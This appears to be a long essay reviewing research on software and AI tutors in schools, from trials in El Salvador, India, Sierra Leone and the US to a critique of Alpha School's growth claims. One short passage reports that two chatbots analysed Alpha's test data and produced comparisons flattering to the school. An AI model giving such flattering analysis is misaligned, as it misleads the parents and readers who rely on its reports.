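The quality of the teaching that software replaced explains much of the difference in results. As Büchel and colleagues point out, Gyan Shala's schools had well-trained staff and innovative methods, while the schools' software gave every child the same kind of practice. In Morazán, El Salvador, the teachers had not mastered the material, and the software started each child at a suitable level. Formal qualifications would have been a poor guide to which lessons were worth keeping, since all the teachers hired in Morazán had university degrees, while Gyan Shala's teachers did not need to have finished secondary school.

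Teaching quality does not so easily explain the results of the Pakistani tablet study. Half of the school principals in that study named poorly qualified teachers as an obstacle to learning, yet giving students the videos on tablets still lowered scores. Supervision may explain the difference. In Morazán, an adult was present while children used the laptops, which were locked in cabinets between sessions, whereas students in Pakistan took the tablets home. The trial in El Salvador therefore suggests that children can practice mathematics with software and no mathematics teacher, but not that they can do it without an adult. Its supervisors had much the same job as the guides in today's software-led schools.

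Later research supports the idea that somebody has to keep students working. In *Strengthening Implementation of Computer-assisted Learning (CAL) to Improve Student Math Outcomes*, J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of policies against poverty, describes a trial in 83 Indian boarding schools that already had access to Khan Academy. Some of the schools also received dedicated staff to get students using it. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal report that use rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks.

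The lessons in El Salvador were added to ordinary lessons, so they could not show what happens when a school gives up some ordinary lessons for software. Muralidharan and Singh tested this in 80 public schools in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Half of the schools moved between a quarter and a half of their mathematics and Hindi lessons to a computer lab, where students used the same adaptive practice software as in Delhi. The regular teacher was supposed to accompany them, and a local assistant looked after the machines. After 18 months, these students were ahead of those in the other schools by 0.22 SD in mathematics and 0.20 SD in Hindi.

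Students' scores on ordinary school exams did not improve. The average eighth grader in these schools worked at a fourth-grade level, so the software often taught material several years below what the exams covered. Students also had less class time for grade-level work. When the program later reduced its assistants to one for every three or four schools, students spent less time on the software and the estimated gains shrank. This comparison was not randomized, but its result is consistent with the boarding school trial.

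Pineda Taveras (2025), in *Essays on the Economics of Education*, reports a similar gain in the Dominican Republic, where ninth-grade classes gave up two of their seven weekly mathematics hours for adaptive practice software. Scores rose by about 0.3 SD. But nine classes where about a fifth of the students also received small-group tutoring from a person did not score significantly better than classes with neither software nor tutoring. Students there used the software less, absences disrupted the sessions, and teachers had not picked the weakest students for tutoring as planned. Nine classes are too few to conclude that tutors do harm, but the result suggests that adding a tutor doesn't help when the tutoring is poorly carried out.

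Adapting to each student does not seem to be enough to make software a successful substitute for teaching. When de Barros and Ganimian (2023) tested adaptation separately, matching computer exercises to each student's level raised average mathematics scores by only 0.05 SD, a difference that chance could explain. Muralidharan and Singh note that most earlier attempts to replace classroom teaching with software had failed. The successes come from mathematics and language practice, usually in classes where students were far apart in level or far behind the curriculum, with an adult present.

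### Improving the lesson instead

A school with weak lessons can also try to improve them. *Participatory teaching improves learning outcomes* (Jakob, Büchel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 440 mathematics teachers in 220 Tanzanian schools. These schools had about 51 students per teacher and few teaching materials, so anything but lecturing would seem difficult there.

Teachers in the program attended a five-day workshop and three refresher meetings. They learned to involve students more actively, connect mathematics to everyday life, make teaching aids from local materials and work with colleagues to manage large classes. Eighteen months later, their students scored 0.13 SD higher on the national mathematics exam, and the share with top grades rose from 12% to 17%. The average gain only just reached statistical significance, but it was on an exam that the researchers had not designed.

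Half of the trained teachers also received a laptop with Khan Academy material to improve their own mathematics. Their students did no better than those of the other trained teachers. These Tanzanian teachers already answered 78% of a mathematics test correctly, compared with 47% for a sample of Salvadoran teachers on an almost identical test. The bigger problem was probably teaching methods in Tanzania and subject knowledge in El Salvador. A school deciding between software and training would benefit from finding out which problem it has.

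An evaluation should not rely on asking participants afterwards whether a program worked. Jakob and colleagues found that teachers praised the parts of the program that had worked about as much as the parts that had not. For example, 74% of the trained teachers strongly agreed that the program had improved their students' mathematics, but so did 78% of fellow teachers who had only heard about the methods secondhand, and the researchers found no clear gain among the students of this second group.

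Of these trials, the Tanzanian one comes closest to activity-based lessons because it changed how students took part in class. But the workshop combined several methods, and the exam results cannot show which of them helped.

### From exercise programs to AI in a group lesson

Even with better software, the effect of AI will depend on the lesson it replaces as much as it did in Gujarat. If a teacher already runs the jigsaw well, an AI that takes over the teacher's part has a high standard to meet. The standard is much lower where groups get no useful help, or where there is no lesson at all. In Morazán, schools canceled about a quarter of regular lessons because teachers were absent.

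Students using AI probably still need an adult to keep them on task, since a tablet that runs a chatbot usually runs games as well. Pakistan's classroom screens suggest that AI could help most when the teacher sees what it tells students and learns from it. That would be a reason to show an AI's explanation to the whole class now and then, even if every student could read it privately.

The sizes of these effects are a poor guide to what software can now teach alone. In El Salvador, a child who still did not understand after watching a video could ask only a supervisor, whom the researchers had told not to explain the material. A language model can try another explanation, so the older trials may understate what software can now teach. Trials of AI tutors with and without an adult present address this question more directly.

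Software did not replace a discussion, a project or an experiment in any of these trials. The closest they came to hands-on work was the geometry and measurement part of the Salvadoran test, where the software's advantage over teachers was smaller and no longer clear. Büchel and colleagues suggest one reason is that a teacher can hand out rulers and have students measure things in the room.

Almost all the results also come from tests that students took alone. Pineda Taveras looked at motivation, self-confidence and anxiety about mathematics as well, but not at how well students worked together. So the trials cannot test Doucet's worry that a school might improve its measured results while neglecting socialization. A school that gave half of its weekly jigsaw time to software would have to measure cooperation separately to find out whether it had suffered.

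## AI tutors with and without an adult alongside

Few studies of AI in schools can show whether it helps students learn. A Stanford University review of 1,686 papers found only 52 that could test cause and effect, as Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

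Even fewer studies test whether an AI tutor needs an adult beside it. Researchers could test this by giving all students the same tutor and randomly choosing which of them also get an adult. Most trials instead compare classes that use AI with classes that don't, with a teacher in both. These trials can show whether AI improves a lesson with a teacher, but not what would happen without the teacher.

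### AI in place of a class

The result most favorable to replacing a lesson with AI comes from an introductory physics course at Harvard University, taken by life sciences majors. In fall 2023, Greg Kestin, who taught the course, and four colleagues compared its usual classes with an AI tutor that students used in their dorm rooms. The study included 194 students, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). In the first week, one group went to class while the other learned the same topic from the tutor, and the next week they swapped.

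On a test right after the lesson, students who had taken the class averaged 3.6 points and those who had used the AI tutor averaged 4.4. Both groups started at the same level, and the gain with the tutor was about twice as large. Students also spent less time on the AI lesson and said they felt more engaged.

The class was an activity-based lesson, and apparently a good one. Students worked on problems with their peers while the instructor gave feedback, and explanations came only after they had struggled for a while. A one-on-one AI tutor still beat this group lesson with an expert instructor, which is evidence against the assumption that group work always teaches the material better.

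However, Kestin had built much of the teaching into the software. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, the tutor had the correct solutions, the same activities as the class and the feedback notes Kestin planned to use in class. It was instructed to write no more than a few sentences at a time, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try for themselves first. Students also had some supervision, since the sessions took place at set times and a proctor watched over Zoom.

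The trial covered two lessons, on surface tension and fluid flow, and tested students immediately, so it cannot show what they remembered a month later. The researchers also asked about enjoyment and motivation, but they did not measure how well students explained physics to each other, a skill the class let them practice. Kestin does not see the result as a reason to replace human interaction, and would use the tutor to introduce a topic before class, because that requires little knowledge of the particular student, and spend class time on harder problems and group work.

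An AI tutor may do well at simpler jobs without such careful preparation. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor while they prepared for the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. The AI tutors used only two sets of instructions, one for planning lessons and one for the conversation. Both kinds of tutor saw the student's mistakes on a first test but not the questions on the second. Students with AI tutors and students with human tutors made equivalent gains. However, people preparing for graduate school are easier to keep on task than most twelve-year-olds.

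### AI with nobody watching

Teenagers seem to use AI quite differently when left to themselves. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) draws on 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. About 80% of them were using AI by June 2025. They chose their own tools, mostly general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

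After about six months of AI use, students' homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. The losses on entrance exams, which cover several years of material, took about two years to reach their full size of 24% for high school and 18% for college.

The monthly exam loss is very large, at 1.4 standard deviations, partly because the researchers averaged each student's scores over seven to nine subjects, which narrows the spread between students. Measured against the spread in a single subject, the loss is about half as large, but still larger than the gains from almost any school program.

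The harm was concentrated among the 81% of users who seemed to be having the chatbot do their homework. They finished their homework much faster than even the fastest students without AI and got high marks for it, but then did badly in exams. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam scores.

Students chose when to start using AI rather than being randomly assigned, and later reported the date themselves. The researchers compared changes in their scores with those of students who never started, and the two groups had almost identical scores beforehand. Losing interest in school might have led some students both to turn to AI and to stop working, but the researchers found only five non-users whose scores fell this far within six months, so the overall loss is hard to explain without AI. The comparison between fast and slow users is weaker, because a student who works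 through an assignment with a chatbot at hand is probably unusual in ways that earlier exam scores do not show.

Strömberg and colleagues see no contradiction with the Harvard result. Kestin's students were highly motivated and had a tool built to make them think. The Chinese students had tools that would answer almost any homework question, and they mostly did their assignments over the weekend, away from their teachers.

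### A tutor who motivates but does not teach

A school could try to prevent this by having someone sit with the students to keep them working while the AI does the teaching. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) tested this in two American school districts in *Access is Not Enough*. All the children could use the same AI reading program, and some, chosen at random, also had a human tutor.

In the first district, 174 children in grades one to five used the program after school, and after-school staff tutored them. In the second, 181 children in grades one to three used it during the school day. Middle school students who did well in English, rather than adults, served as their tutors.

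The tutors worked with groups of two to five children. They began each half-hour session with a ten-minute check-in, gave the children about 15 minutes on the program and ended with a short reflection. Like guides in a software-led school, they encouraged the children, fixed technical problems and set rules for the group, but did not teach reading. Children without a tutor were supposed to spend the full half hour on the program.

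Without a tutor, 39% of the children in the first district and 47% in the second never used the program, although the schools had set aside time for at least two sessions a week. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second. Children who did use it tended to be stronger students and were less likely to receive special education, so the program mostly missed those who needed the practice.

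With a tutor, children read 71% more stories in the first district and 80% more in the second, even though the check-ins left them half as much time for the program. The totals were still small. In the first district, the number of stories rose from 0.28 a week to about 0.48. Over the whole program, a tutor added roughly 22 minutes of use in one district and 98 minutes in the other, while the software's maker recommended 30 minutes every week. Reading scores did not improve. The tutors also made no clear difference to the share of children who ever opened the program, so they mainly increased use among children who would have used it anyway.

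Differences between schools may matter as much as having a tutor. In the second district, children without a tutor averaged 18 minutes a week at one school and three minutes at the other. That gap was larger than the effect of a tutor at either school. Only 25 children took part at the first school, so the gap could be due to chance. It could also mean that a school's routines matter more than whether a child has a tutor.

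Other research on the same arrangement is more encouraging. Robinson and colleagues cite *Human Tutoring Improves the Impact of AI Tutor Use on Learning Outcomes* (Gurung and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that human support increases both students' use of the AI tutor and the number of tasks they complete. The human tutors in that research worked remotely, and students spent the entire session on the software. Aleven, Branstetter and colleagues (2023) studied a similar arrangement in three low-income urban middle schools, without random assignment.

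The amount of practice is a likely reason for the difference. In the Indian boarding schools where Oreopoulos and colleagues found large gains, students practiced for 47 minutes a week. Children working with Robinson's tutors practiced far less. Robinson's trials show that a friendly person in the room is not enough to make a program work, but they provide little evidence about what the AI could have taught children who used it properly.

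### A teacher who leads the lesson

In Sierra Leone, teachers kept control of the whole lesson and used AI for part of it. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 1,763 students in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade mathematics classes at 12 schools. For eight weeks, half of the classes used a study mode of Google's chatbot, Gemini, in two of their four weekly lessons, while the others had ordinary lessons.

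The teacher began each AI lesson by explaining its aims and finding out what students already knew. Students then worked in pairs with one tablet or computer. The "driver" typed, the "navigator" took notes and helped think of questions, and they swapped roles in the next lesson. Teachers had prepared the first messages for students to type and had written the beginnings of questions on the blackboard. While students worked, the teacher walked around, kept pairs on task and helped those who could not think of a good question. Afterwards the class discussed what it had learned, and the teacher summed up.

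Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (SD) on a test that an outside company designed and marked, though the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google equates the gain with more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries, but this comparison reflects how slowly students there usually learn as much as it reflects the chatbot's effect.

Stronger students gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 SD for a student who started 1 SD above average, but only about 0.06 SD for one who started 1 SD below. Google suspects that weaker students gained less because of problems with motivation and reading, and because they were unfamiliar with computers. A teacher using this kind of lesson would need to spend extra time with the weaker pairs.

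Of these trials, this one comes closest to an activity-based lesson, and students used the AI far more than in the American reading trials. About 69% reached the 12 hours the researchers had asked for, and classes averaged 15. But each school had a monitor on site to charge the devices and deal with faults, which most schools would not have.

The trial also does not show how much of the gain came from Gemini. The AI lessons differed from ordinary ones in their pair work and class discussion too, and better teaching methods alone raised scores in Tanzania. Better teachers in the AI classes are an unlikely explanation, because all the teachers had the same training and many taught both kinds of class. Every class had a teacher, so the trial did not test what Gemini would achieve without one. Google itself says the teachers' role was as essential as the chatbot's.

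In a Tennessee trial, a teacher was present, but students spent most of the lesson practicing individually. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on this two-year trial in 18 middle schools, where students who had fallen behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions. A teacher or specialist led each group of about four to eight students. The researchers randomly chose which grades would spend these sessions on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and does not give answers.

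Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, with most of the gain in the second year, when students practiced more. Based on earlier research, about the same gain would be expected from the same amount of Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor. In 14 of the 18 schools, the other grades also used practice programs at least some of the time, so the comparison is not simply between AI and a teacher, or even between software and no software.

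In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers the researchers' higher estimate of 0.14 SD, which is for students who took part throughout the second year. It adjusts for students who left the remedial sessions as their scores improved, and would be too high if those students kept some of the benefit. Even if the gain was 0.14 SD, the scores provide no evidence that talking to the AI caused it.

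A teacher can also affect results by connecting the software with the rest of the lesson. Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, published by a British company that sells mathematics software, describes two trials of the company's ordinary homework platform. The successful trial, with 3,448 students, showed no visible benefit after six months but a gain of about 0.3 SD after two years. Teachers in that trial started the next day's lesson with the homework question that most students had got wrong. In the less successful trial, only a third of teachers used the platform in class. The company attributes the different results to how teachers used the platform, but that use was not randomly assigned.

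University trials show that having an instructor in charge doesn't guarantee a good result. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, tested an AI tutor with 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. The second trial mostly used supervised paper exams, on which students could not have used AI to raise their scores. Because both trials had instructors, an instructor's presence cannot explain the difference. Having instructors design the AI for their own course, as Kestin did, may help, but the 19-university trial did not compare instructors' designs with anyone else's.

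### AI that advises a human tutor

The human tutor has the largest role when students never talk to the AI. Tutor CoPilot, developed at Stanford University, gives human tutors three suggested replies during a text chat with a student. The tutor can use one, edit it or ask for more. Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* summarizes a trial with 1,000 elementary school students in spring 2024. Students whose tutors had the AI were four percentage points more likely to master a topic than those whose tutors worked without it.

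The gain was up to nine points among students of the less experienced and lower-rated tutors. The AI seems to have improved how tutors taught. Those who had it were ten points more likely to ask students to explain their thinking, while tutors without it relied more on general encouragement. The AI was a complement to human teaching, much like Pakistan's classroom videos.

A teacher with six groups could not use such a tool in the same way. Tutors in an online chat have time to read three suggestions before they answer, but a teacher standing at a table has to answer at once and would have to look away from the students to read a screen.

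### Why the results disagree

These trials disagree partly because students given the same access to AI use it very differently. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. They then tested everyone without AI, immediately and a week later. Access to AI raised scores on both tests. The gain lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the pattern matches the Chinese homework records.

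That choice depends partly on what the AI will answer. Strömberg and colleagues discuss a trial with about 1,000 Turkish high school students. Students whose chatbot gave direct answers did better on practice problems but 17% worse on a closed-book exam. According to Oreopoulos and Low, a version that only gave guidance avoided this harm. Eedi describes a chess study by some of the same researchers, in which players who could ask for hints whenever they liked did worse than players who received tips at fixed intervals. Those who could ask did so even though they knew it was bad for their learning.

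In Tennessee, the AI tutor Khanmigo withheld answers, but students hardly asked it anything. Although 96% tried it at least once, in the second year the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages, 39% were bare answers to the AI's questions and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

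The wish to save effort may explain both why students overuse a chatbot that gives answers and why they ignore one that makes more work by replying to a question with another question. A keen student will accept the extra work, as Kestin's students did, but Chalkbeat quotes Oreopoulos as saying that most students don't use the tutor that way. Limiting what the AI can answer therefore protects students from the harm of overuse but doesn't give them a reason to talk to it.

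In January 2026, Khan Academy tried to get students to use its AI tutor more by making the chat window open automatically during exercises, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to the tutor. In a small companion experiment in one class, the researchers required some students to use an AI tutor after making mistakes. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

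In the Sierra Leone lessons, teachers supplied the first message, put ideas for further questions on the board and gave each student a partner. Students looked for direct answers in only 5% of their conversations, and 97% of messages were about mathematics. The contrast with Tennessee isn't proof, because Google used its own AI to classify the messages and the two groups of students differed in many ways. Still, it suggests that the teacher's job includes making good questions part of the task, as well as keeping order.

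### Which trials test the adult's contribution

The trials answer different questions because different things varied between their groups.

| Trial | Students with the AI arrangement | Comparison students |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | AI tutor, with a proctor on Zoom | Instructor and classmates, no AI |
| Reading in two US districts | AI program and a tutor who motivates | The same AI program, no assigned tutor |
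| Sierra Leone | Teacher, pair work and AI | Teacher and ordinary lessons |
| Tennessee | Teacher or specialist, Khan Academy and AI tutor | Teacher or specialist, often with other software |
| Tutor CoPilot | Human tutor advised by AI | Human tutor alone |

Only the two reading trials kept the AI the same and changed who was with the students. The children without a tutor were still at a school or an after-school program, presumably with other adults nearby, so neither trial tested children entirely on their own. The Harvard trial removed both the instructor and the classmates, so the AI's advantage could have come from removing either. The researchers favor the explanation that some students might have learned more from the class if they had not had to match the pace of slower or faster classmates.

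None of these trials compares a teacher with a guide while students use the same AI tutor. A school would need that comparison before replacing its teachers with guides. The closest evidence is still the older trial in El Salvador, where having a qualified teacher made little difference to the software's results. The teacher's knowledge might matter even less with a chatbot. But a chatbot also gives students an easy way to avoid thinking, and a teacher who knows the subject may notice this sooner.

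For solo practice, schools have some reason to think that a reliable adult with a firm routine matters more than a teaching qualification. They have much less evidence about group work. The tutors in the reading trials met children in small groups, but the children read separately, and in Tennessee each student followed an individual plan. Students in Sierra Leone worked in pairs but took the test alone, and Google could not link their conversations to individual scores because they shared devices.

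In *The Impact of Customized AI Tutoring on Group Learning*, Brown (2026) registered a plan for a trial in which some discussion sections would use an AI tool on practice problems and others would work without it. Teaching assistants would be available in every section, so the trial would not compare using the tool with and without an adult present. Its main outcomes are quiz and exam grades, which would not show whether students with the tool had stopped asking each other for help.

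## Schools that teach academic subjects without teachers

Some schools have replaced teachers with guides before any trial has compared the two. Alpha School, the network where Carl Hendrick works, has gone furthest. MacKenzie Price co-founded it in Austin, Texas, in 2014, and the software billionaire Joe Liemandt later put $1 billion into the school and its technology, according to The Texas Tribune. By fall 2026 it had about 1,500 students on roughly 50 campuses, some of which charged $75,000 a year (Arshad, 2026, *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day*).

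### A day at Alpha

CNN's *What if I told you this school had no teachers?*, by Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson, describes a school day that starts just before nine with a group activity introducing a life skill. Students then put on headsets and work at laptops for four half-hour sessions, in mathematics, science, social studies and language, plus 20 minutes on extras such as test-taking. They spend the rest of the day in workshops on subjects like managing money, communication and solving problems.

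Alpha School students who miss their benchmarks continue past the two-hour goal for academic work, Scientific American reports. Five Twelve Thirteen's *Alpha School's Secret Sauce*, a blog post by a public school mathematics teacher in Colorado, draws on a detailed review of the program by Edward Nevraumont. In that account, the academic part of the day ran from 8:30 to noon, including a morning meeting and frequent breaks, and some students also worked in the evenings and at weekends.

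Alpha's platform, TimeBack, picks each student's next video, reading or quiz. Students must answer more than 90% of the questions on a topic correctly before they can move on. Hendrick told Newsweek's Krudy and Miller, in *Can AI Teach a Day’s Lessons in Two Hours?*, that the software logs how long students pause and whether they are guessing on multiple-choice questions, and combines such data over weeks and months. A "waste meter" measures inactivity, off-task clicking and attempts to skip tasks, according to Founded's *After a two-hour session with AI, the school day shifts*. Staff and parents receive the data.

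Most of what Alpha markets as an AI tutor is closer to adaptive practice software. Alpha more or less concedes this in *Alpha Bans ChatGPT in Academics. Here's Why*, which predicts that a student asked about the AI tutor would look blank and mention apps such as AlphaRead. Until 2025 the main program was IXL, which many ordinary schools use, and the school used almost no generative AI. TimeBack now uses AI to write lessons and questions.

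Alpha keeps chatbots out of academic work because it thinks students would use them to cheat and stop thinking for themselves. In the school records from central China, exam scores fell among students who seemed to have chatbots do their homework, so the worry is reasonable. But Alpha also cites Kestin's Harvard physics trial in support of its approach, and the tutor in that trial was a chatbot that held back answers. Banning chatbots prevents the harm, but it may also take away a stuck student's chance to ask for another explanation, so what the adults in the room are allowed to do matters more.

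### What guides may and may not do

Alpha says its guides do "zero academic teaching". They set high expectations, encourage students, talk with them one-on-one during the software sessions and lead the afternoon workshops. They don't plan academic lessons or grade homework. They need a bachelor's degree in any field but no teaching qualification, and Alpha pays them at least $100,000 a year, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses*.

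Jennifer Gabler, a former mathematics teacher, has three children at Alpha's campus in Brownsville, Texas, and says they have thrived there. She told CNN that when children are stuck, the guides encourage them to work it out alone, often with a YouTube link or a Google search. She likes the guides but also sees a place for a teacher who understands the material and can step in. Alpha employs qualified specialists for reading, handwriting and children with particular learning needs, so some students do get academic help from a person.

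The tutors in the American reading trials had a similar job, but Alpha has stronger ways to motivate students. Children compete on leaderboards and earn "Alpha Bucks", and rewards have included cash and overseas trips. The school is best known for its AI, but it describes motivation as 90% of its solution.

### Adults still run the group activities

Alpha's workshops are team projects led by adults. Fifth graders have run an Airbnb rental, second graders have trained for a five-kilometer run, and high school students have staged a musical. Younger students follow a structured program of workshops, while older ones spend years on their own project with a mentor. Alpha promotes the workshops as collaborative and screen-free.

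The model therefore replaces academic instruction but not adult-led social learning. A guide whose fifth graders are arguing over who answers the guests' complaints does much the same work as a teacher running a jigsaw activity. Alpha has not tried to automate this work, and its high pay for guides suggests it considers the work difficult.

A school with this timetable would lose academic lessons that are also group activities. Children would read about Joseph Pulitzer alone in the morning and practice working together on something else in the afternoon. They might well learn to cooperate, but they would get less practice at explaining academic ideas to classmates or finding flaws in someone else's argument. Justin Reich, who directs the Teaching Systems Lab at MIT, told CNN that the school experiences people value most are "more orchestral than individual".

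Whether the workshops succeed is hard to tell, because the results Alpha publishes come mainly from tests of mathematics, reading, language and science.

### What "twice as fast" means

Alpha promises that students will learn twice as much as their peers. It bases the claim on MAP Growth, which schools across the United States use and which adjusts its difficulty to each student. Piper (2026), in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, explains the calculation. A third grader who reads at the 50th percentile might be expected to gain 7 points between fall and winter, the median gain for such children. If the child gains 14, Alpha calls it "2x growth".

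Dividing a student's gain by the expected gain can give misleading results when the expected gain is close to zero, as it often is in high school. A ninth grader at the 90th percentile in reading is expected to gain only 0.23 points from fall to spring. If the student gains 2 points, which could easily be chance, the formula gives roughly nine times the normal growth. Averaging that multiple with that of a student who grew exactly as expected gives about five. Peter Naimoli, an Alpha parent, alleges that the school averages students' multiples in this way to get its headline figure of 2.6.

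Alpha School's *Alpha’s Mid-Year Report Card Is In. Here’s What the Data Actually Says* has the same problem. Liemandt had two chatbots, Gemini and Claude, analyze the network's results for it. Eleventh graders had the highest multiple in mathematics, 5.0, because they gained 10 points compared with a normal gain of 2. Kindergartners gained 22 points but had a lower multiple. The chatbots also compared Alpha with schools such as Phillips Exeter, which don't publish MAP scores, by estimating how Alpha's students would score on a college admissions test. The comparisons were flattering to Alpha.

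Counting how many students reached the target avoids the averaging problem. According to *The future of education isn't here* (Riley, 2026), The New York Times did this in October 2026 with data provided by Alpha. Only 42% of students learned twice as fast in both mathematics and reading. Among students up to eighth grade, about half missed the mathematics target and roughly one in five missed the reading target. About a fifth of Alpha's private school students started the year at or below the national median in mathematics, and only 37% of that group reached the target by winter.

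These figures contradict the marketing, but Alpha's students may still learn at least as much as they would elsewhere. The expected gain is a median, so about half of similar students nationally gain less, and fewer than half double it. If about half of Alpha's younger students doubled it in mathematics, the school probably did better than average. The result for students who started behind is more worrying, because a public school would most want the software to help those students.

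### Who attends, and what a fair test would need

Alpha's students are both selected by the school and self-selected. Meyer's *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?* lists the filters. Most families must be able to pay at least $40,000 a year, though Brownsville charges $10,000. Children attend a trial day, and parents attend an interview. The application calls for children "functioning within a typical range of ability and independence" who have never been suspended or expelled. Price also looks for children who are "coachable" and want to attend, and has described offering to tell a reluctant child's parents that the school had rejected the child.

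A parent who commented on the Five Twelve Thirteen post objected that selection can explain high scores but not fast growth. The parent's daughter started at the 97th percentile in mathematics and gained 17 points by winter, while the average child with that starting score gained 7. This is a good reply to anyone who points only to Alpha's high scores, but the comparison accounts only for the starting score, as Libby Hills, who advises the British government on AI in education, told Newsweek. Two children with the same score in September may differ in how hard they are willing to work and how much help they get at home. Piper adds that Alpha offers students large prizes for doing well on the test, so some of the growth may come from extra effort on the day.

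Even if Alpha's students do learn faster because of the school, the AI may not be the reason. Five Twelve Thirteen compared growth before and after Alpha replaced its older programs with TimeBack, a project that cost more than $100 million. Growth was about 2.6 times the norm with the older programs, and about 2.5 times in mathematics and 2.8 times in reading with TimeBack. The blogger concludes that motivation drives the results, but admits that the new figures are rough averages across grades of different sizes. The same parent argued that TimeBack was new and full of bugs, and that students already near the top are harder to speed up. Either explanation could be right, but nobody outside Alpha has the data to check.

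Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, told CNN that Alpha refuses to allow independent studies. Alpha replied that its critics are unfamiliar with its approach and that it has hired learning scientists and other researchers to assess its results. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the MAP tests, told Scientific American that scores on those tests can't be attributed to a particular program or school.

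Alpha could allow a fair test at any campus with more suitable applicants than places by admitting students by lottery. Researchers could then follow everyone who entered, including those who lost the lottery and those who later left the school. Lottery winners and losers would take the same tests without prizes, then retake them some months later to measure what they remembered. The researchers would also need to count the hours children worked at home, since part of Alpha's claim is that academic work takes only two hours a day.

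A lottery for places would test only the combined effect of the software, guides and rewards. To find out whether the school can do without teachers, Alpha would also have to assign some students a guide and others a teacher who is free to explain the material, with the same software and rewards for both. To find out what students lose by studying academic subjects alone, researchers could ask groups of them to solve an unfamiliar problem together.

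### Complaints about lessons and pressure

404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* draws on former employees and leaked documents. According to the documents, Alpha's own staff found that AI-written lessons sometimes did "more harm than good". The reporter also found multiple-choice questions that made no sense, according to WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026). Alpha told WBUR that it "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" in the report. Another Alpha spokesperson told Scientific American that Hendrick's team spends its days looking for flaws to improve the lessons.

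Every school sometimes gives students faulty questions. In an ordinary class, puzzled students tell the teacher, who can drop the question on the spot. In a school without academic teachers, the guide may not know the subject well enough to tell whether the question is faulty or the child is confused. If the school requires 90% accuracy before students move on, a faulty question could also hold a child back for some time.

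Both former guides and parents have complained about the pressure on students. Some told Wired that students worked late into the night to meet the school's goals. In Brownsville, about half a dozen families raised concerns in the 2023–24 school year, and some parents described children in tears over their daily metrics. One of them, Jessica Lopez, told CNN that her two daughters had met their targets on paper but were behind when they moved to a public school.

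Alpha denies any link between its schools and anxiety. It told CNN that the Brownsville school was at the time using a hybrid of school and homeschooling that was "confusing and ineffective", and that it has since changed almost everything about the school. Alpha told The Texas Tribune that it had given Wired documents contradicting the main claims in Wired's article. It didn't share them with the Tribune, saying that some of the strongest evidence was in children's private records.

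These accounts don't show how common such problems are. Gabler's children were at the same campus in the same year and did well. Two former guides told CNN that their contracts included non-disclosure agreements. Alpha says these protect proprietary information, but they also make it harder to hear from staff.

Five Twelve Thirteen describes one case that is relevant to the ban on teaching. A girl got stuck on multiplying three-digit numbers and spent hours outside school on the lesson. By the time she finished it, she had fallen behind on her other goals, which caused her more and more stress, and she left the school. Multiplying three-digit numbers takes several steps, and a teacher watching her work through one problem might have seen which step she was getting wrong.

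### The same model in free schools

Unbound Academy, a publicly funded online school in Arizona, offers a rough test of Alpha's approach without selective admissions. Price led its board, and the school promised in its application to bring Alpha's methods to ordinary students for free. Arizona approved it in December 2024, and it opened in fall 2025. Several other states rejected similar applications. Meyer compared its targets with its first-year results on state tests.

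| Share of students proficient | Level expected without the program | First-year target | Result | Arizona average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34% | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| English | 40% | 65% | 28% | 42% |

Meyer acknowledges that the students may have arrived further behind than the school had predicted. The share of students who are proficient at the end of a year also doesn't measure how much they learned during it. Meyer still thinks the results suggest that selecting successful students is much easier than producing them.

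But besides having different admissions, Unbound is completely online, unlike Alpha's campuses, so its students have no guide in the room. In the reading trials, many children never opened the software even with adults nearby. Unbound's results are therefore poor evidence about what the same software could do in a classroom with a good guide, but better evidence against the idea that it can be sent to children who have no school.

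Texas Preparatory School, a charter school in Austin, also used Alpha's program. The school was already facing closure when the partnership began, so any program would have had difficulty succeeding there. In May 2025, an Alpha leader told state officials that most students had been failing the state exams but that 50% to 60% were now passing. State figures obtained by The Texas Tribune show that the share passing rose from 19% to 21%, far below what Alpha reported, and that the share working at grade level fell from 10% to zero.

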